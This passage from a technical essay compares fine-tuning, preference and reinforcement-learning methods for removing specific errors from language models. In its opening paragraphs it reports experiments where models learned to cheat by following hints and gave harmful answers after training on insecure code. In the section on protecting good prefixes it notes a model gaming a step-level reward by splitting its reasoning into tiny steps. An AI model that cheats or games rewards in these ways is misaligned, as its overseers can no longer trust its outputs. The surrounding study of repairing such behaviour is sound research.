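The researchers counted how often a hint switched a model's answer to the wrong option on questions it got right without the hint. SFT on right answers alone cut this rate from 70.3% to 5.9% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 71.9% to 3.9% for Qwen3-4B. This made the models harder to mislead than they were before they learned to cheat, when their rates were 26.1% and 19.8%.

SFT also worked when there was no hint to target. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. SFT on 500 general safety examples lowered that rate to 3.8%.

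These improvements didn't always survive further training. After training on 2,000 new examples of cheating, the repaired GPT-OSS-20B followed the hint 35.5% of the time. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average, did no better (36.3%). GRPO held up better for the insecure-code model, which gave harmful answers 6.3% of the time after 18,000 further examples of insecure code, compared with 14.8% with SFT. The main comparison doesn't include DPO.

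By contrast, *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* found that SFT on correct answers to science questions barely lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong ones.

The difference may arise because one rule, ignoring the hint, fixes every case of cheating, whereas each science question depends on its own fact. Decimal comparison resembles the cheating case, since one rule covers all pairs of numbers. In fine-tuning experiments by Yuchi and colleagues, SFT removed about 80% of errors on new number comparisons, which fits this explanation. Premise 1 therefore seems most plausible for errors that the SFT data covers neither directly nor through a rule that carries over to them.

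### How common the last-token case is

The harm from a likely wrong token depends partly on how often good and bad answers really do match until the end. In ordinary preference data this seems rare. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, shortened both answers in every preference pair to the same fraction of their length and trained on what remained. They trained reward models on three datasets and measured how often these models scored the better answer higher on a standard test. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on the first dataset and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

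| Share of each answer kept | Reward model, Skywork | Reward model, UltraFeedback | Reward model, RLHFlow | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 24.9% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 25.2% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 24.9% |
| 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 21.1% |

*Shallow Preference Signals* reports that discarding the second half of every answer did almost no harm and sometimes helped. DPO on only the first quarter left the model's win rate at about 21%, where it was before training. The preference signal was also concentrated early in answers written by people, so the pattern isn't just a by-product of how language models generate text.

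Late errors may still be harmful. A judge that compares whole answers may reward a confident opening and overlook a wrong number at the end. Qi and colleagues themselves warn that training on shortened answers may improve the metrics while moving a model further from what people value.

The illustration uses the decimal question. One answer begins "9.9 is greater than 9.11" and the other "9.11 is greater than 9.9", so they differ by the third token and still differ when cut in half. If the answers were "The larger number is 9.9" and "The larger number is 9.11", cutting them in half would leave two identical texts, and DPO would learn nothing from them. So whether an error falls on the last token can depend on the wording, which developers control when they write the data.

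In worked solutions, the error usually comes after a good start but before the last token. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first 34% of the steps were correct. Bad answers whose only bad token is the last are less common, and are mostly short answers in which one token decides everything, such as a multiple-choice letter, a label or a date.

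### Aiming SFT at the error

Under premise 3, training needs a signal against the flawed answer, but a stronger signal *for* the right token may be enough. In the earlier 500-token solution, the decisive token receives only about 2% of SFT's push. Multiplying that token's loss by 50 raises its share to about half, and leaving every other token out of the loss raises it to 100%.

With free logits, this would not change where training ends up, because each position learns independently. In a real network, all 500 tokens change the same weights, and developers limit the size of each update to avoid damaging the model. Much of each update then goes to adjusting incidental wording.

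DPO is attractive for near-identical pairs because its loss doesn't push on the shared prefix, and SFT has the same property when it trains on the diverging token alone. In the free-logit example with the unlikely prefix, one step on the last token alone lowers the flawed answer's probability from 0.0006 to about 0.0003, whereas a step of ordinary SFT raises it to 0.023. Training on that token alone still has SFT's other limits, including a gradient that shrinks as the right token becomes likely.

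Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, tried this kind of training on a different problem. They wanted models to obey instructions about their reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese, use only capital letters or avoid commas. The method has four steps:

- The model writes a solution.
- An editor, which is either a script or GPT-5, finds the first place where the solution breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible.
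- The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor steps in again if necessary, up to ten times.
- Training applies the SFT loss only to the replaced text, which averages less than two tokens per edit. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the rest.

They compared several ways of training Qwen3-32B. The "fixed edits" come from the original model's solutions, while the "fresh edits" come from the model as it changes during training. The last column is a set of olympiad mathematics problems without any reasoning instructions, which measures side effects:

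| Training | Obeys trained instructions | Obeys new instructions | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| SFT on whole corrected solutions | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| SFT on fixed edits only | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| SFT on fresh edits only | 97% | 34% | 59% |
| SFT on whole solutions by GPT-5 | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO | 64% | 30% | 60% |

The second and third rows are the most informative to compare because both used the same corrected solutions. Restricting the loss to the edits more than doubled obedience, from 40% to 87%. The extra penalty contributed little to this gain, since obedience was still 85% without it. However, removing the penalty reduced obedience to new instructions to 30%. A second model, Nvidia's Nemotron, showed the same pattern, with 50% for whole solutions and 79% for fixed edits.

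This is good evidence that SFT can fail because its training signal is spread across too many tokens, even when the data contains the right correction. It is less clear that the result applies to factual errors. A few corrected tokens can switch a model into Chinese, which it can already write, but they may not make it compare decimals correctly. The editor also has to know the right token.

Each edit would make a preference pair, with the replacement as the chosen text and the model's own words as the rejected text. Yakovleva and colleagues write down the DPO loss for such pairs but leave a systematic comparison to future work, so it isn't known whether making the original words less likely would add anything to making the replacement more likely. The method still needs flawed answers, because the editor has to find the place to correct. Developers who already have preference pairs could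 use them in the same way, by finding the first difference and training only on the chosen token there.

### Penalties without pairs

Developers can also penalise a wrong token directly. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced such a loss years before DPO to stop models from repeating themselves. With greedy decoding, 43% of the short word sequences in their baseline model's text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For one wrong token, the loss at a position is

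L = −log p(right) − α × log(1 − p(wrong))

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the SFT loss, and the second shrinks as the wrong token becomes less likely. Welleck and colleagues didn't need annotators to choose the wrong tokens. They penalised words that had already appeared in the text, and in a later stage, phrases that the model repeated in its own output.

For the decimal question, the wrong token would be "11". With α = 1 and the usual starting probabilities, one step of size 1 changes the logits of "9", "11" and the other token by +1.15, −1.20 and +0.05. The probability of "11" falls from 0.60 to 0.15, compared with 0.32 under SFT.

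The penalty lowers the wrong token's logit in proportion to the token's probability, so it fades as the error becomes rare. That is a weakness if the goal is to remove the error completely, but it also avoids pushing hard on tokens that are already unlikely. The plain negative gradient instead pushes hardest on unlikely tokens, which causes the squeezing effect.

Penalising the *whole* flawed answer recreates the SFT problem in reverse. With the token probabilities from the start of the running example, the plain negative gradient lowers the logits of the six shared tokens by a total of 0.96 and that of "11" by 0.45, so about two thirds of the reduction falls on correct tokens. An unlikelihood penalty on all seven tokens would put 90% of the reduction on the shared prefix. In a 500-token solution whose only error is at the end, the plain negative gradient would put about 99% of the reduction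 on correct tokens.

The table compares one step of size 1 on free logits, starting from 0.3 on "9", 0.6 on "11" and 0.1 on another token. The sizes depend on settings such as α and DPO's β (both 1 here), so the effect on the prefix is the more meaningful difference:

| Training signal | Shared prefix | "9" after the step | "11" after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the whole reference answer | Pushed up | 0.59 | 0.32 |
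| SFT on the last token only | No push | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| SFT plus unlikelihood penalty on "11" | Pushed up | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Negative gradient on the whole flawed answer | Pushed down | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| DPO on the pair | No push | 0.52 | 0.38 |

He et al. tried a whole-answer penalty on their cheating models. Training raised the loss on cheating solutions while lowering it on ordinary questions without hints. Afterward, Qwen3-4B followed the hints only 0.6% of the time, but it also answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly. GPT-OSS-20B still followed the hints 44.7% of the time. Qwen3-4B's low accuracy may be partly due to the penalty also falling on correct text in the cheating solutions, though a penalty without a lower limit can break a model in other ways too.

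### Protecting the good start of a bad answer

Liu and colleagues address the same problem in reinforcement learning. GRPO gives every token in a wrong solution the same negative score, including tokens in correct early steps. If a right and a wrong solution share their first two steps, training on the right one makes those steps more likely, while training on the wrong one makes them less likely.

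Their method uses a separate model to score each step and treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. A right solution gets a reward of 1. In a wrong solution, the tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. Training then subtracts the average reward of the sampled solutions, which leaves the correct steps of a wrong solution with a higher reward than the incorrect ones.

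At first the model exploited this reward by splitting its reasoning into many tiny steps, which moved more text in front of the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct opening, a stretch as long as the prompt. The final version beat GRPO in average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks on all three models:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | With protected prefix |
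|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, without thinking mode | 37.1% | 42.9% | 44.8% |

The gains of 1.4 to 1.9 points are consistent but small compared with what GRPO had already achieved. Punishing good prefixes seems to hurt performance, though evidently not enough to stop reinforcement learning from working.

Liu and colleagues also tried to show that correct openings are valuable in themselves. On 8 of 30 competition problems, a model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they drew 32 continuations from every such opening. That could add up to about a thousand extra attempts per problem, some of which might have succeeded even from scratch.

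The method can't help with "The larger number is 9.11", because that answer is a single step, with no earlier correct step to protect. A near-identical pair doesn't need that protection under DPO, because the shared prefix cancels out of the loss. This is an advantage of pairs over unpaired penalties, but it applies only up to the point where the two answers first differ.

### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

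Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward samples several answers from the model, uses a program to mark each as right or wrong, then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the model gets the decimal question wrong 35% of the time, a batch of eight samples will contain at least one wrong answer 97% of the time. The samples also include errors in other wordings, such as "9.11 is bigger", which neither SFT on a single reference answer nor a single preference pair would cover.

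A batch of samples can act much like a set of preference pairs. Suppose all eight answers begin "The larger number is 9.", three end in "9" and five end in "11". With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.375, so each right answer scores +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. The scores add up to zero, so the pushes on the shared prefix cancel, and the total push up on "9" equals the total push down on "11", as in DPO.

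This fails when all the answers in a batch get the same mark, because every score is then zero. A model that outputs 9.11 in 99% of its answers would produce eight wrong samples 92% of the time and learn nothing from them. Something similar probably happened in the experiments of Yakovleva and colleagues, where Qwen3-32B never followed the instruction to reason in JSON, a structured data format, either before training or after GRPO. SFT on edits raised compliance to 75% with fixed edits and 95% with fresh ones, because the editor supplied the correct text, as a written reference answer also does.

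Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two halves of the signal. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, in one run using only its right answers and in another only its wrong ones. The table shows how many test problems the model solved with one attempt, and how many it solved at least once in 256 attempts:

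| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO, both kinds | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| PPO, both kinds | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both kinds, right answers at one tenth the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Pushing down wrong answers produced most of the improvement even though the model never trained on a correct one, which supports premise 3. But training only on right answers came within 1.6 points of that result for a single attempt, and did better by 1.6 and 1.7 points on two smaller competition sets, AIME 2025 and AMC23. Pushing down wrong answers has a clearer advantage in the last column. Training on right answers concentrated the model on a few solutions, so it could no longer solve some problems that it had sometimes solved before.

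The negative signal had a larger advantage with Qwen3-4B. With thinking mode off, training on right answers didn't help, while training against wrong ones raised single-attempt accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the model reached with thinking on.

The penalty covers the whole wrong answer, including its good prefix, yet it did little apparent damage. Zhu and colleagues point out that the penalty's push on a token shrinks as the token's probability approaches one, so ordinary words the model is sure of hardly change. It also stops once the model no longer produces the error.

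However, a penalty alone doesn't identify the right answer. It moves probability to other tokens in proportion to how likely they already are. Penalizing "11" therefore helps the second most likely token most, whether that is "9" or another wrong token. Zhu and colleagues used Qwen models that were already strong in mathematics, and they recommend their method for models of that kind. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training only on answers to avoid moved models steadily towards the answers they eventually gave, unlike the negative part of PPO and GRPO. Results from negative-only training therefore may not show what the negative signal does in ordinary reinforcement learning.

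### When comparisons are worth collecting

Comparisons have the strongest case when no program can check the answer and people find it easier to choose than to write. Summaries are an example. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, trained Pythia models on people's preferences between summaries. GPT-4o then compared the results with summaries written by humans:

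| Training | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on the original pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| SFT, then DPO on new pairs ranked by a reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |

To make the new pairs, the SFT model generated 25 summaries of each text, and the reward model picked the best and worst. This reward model was trained on the same preference data as DPO, so the extra gain didn't come from more human judgements.

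The gain is surprising because the paper proves that a separate reward model leads to the same result as DPO if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum. (The "likelihood" in the title is that of the preference labels, so the theorem doesn't imply that preference training is equivalent to SFT.) The proposed explanation for the gain is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that a simple judge takes less data to learn.

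That explanation gives little reason to collect human preferences for the decimal question. Checking whether 9.9 is the larger number requires the same comparison as answering the question. A one-line program makes that comparison without error, so a reward model trained on people's choices could at best match it.

If developers do collect pairs, the rejected answer should probably be a plausible mistake. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* trained a second copy of the model on wrong answers, then scored each multiple-choice option by subtracting its log-likelihood under the second copy from its log-likelihood under the first. Accuracy on science questions was 60% for the base model, 66% after SFT and 81% with the second copy. Training the second copy on wrong options from the same question helped most, followed by training it on answers to other questions.

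Part of this gain may not come from learning from mistakes, because accuracy reached 70% even when the second copy had trained on unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano". Subtracting its score presumably corrects for phrases that are likely after any question. The combined model also can't easily generate text, so the result shows that wrong answers contain useful information but not that DPO would make use of it. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) extends the idea of plausible mistakes by using reinforcement learning to train a model to write wrong solutions with convincing reasoning, which then serve as training data.

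The machine-learning educator Sebastian Raschka argues that SFT alone may solve the problem. He would add preference tuning "only for a measured failure that pairwise data represents well", because another stage adds annotation costs and can damage the model's existing abilities. DPO, for example, tends to lower the probability of good answers. Where automatic checks such as unit tests and numerical comparisons are available, he prefers them to style judgements.

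For decimal comparison, this advice means starting with SFT on many different pairs of numbers, then measuring the error rate on new pairs with both sampling and greedy decoding. If errors remain and the model sometimes gets those comparisons right, reinforcement learning with a checking program can train on the model's own mistakes. If it almost never gets them right, training on the corrected token is a better next step because it doesn't require the model to produce the right answer first. Preference pairs would also work in principle, and they are easy to make here because a program can write both answers. But no published experiment has compared DPO with SFT on the diverging token using the same near-identical pairs, so the case for preferring DPO is still theoretical.
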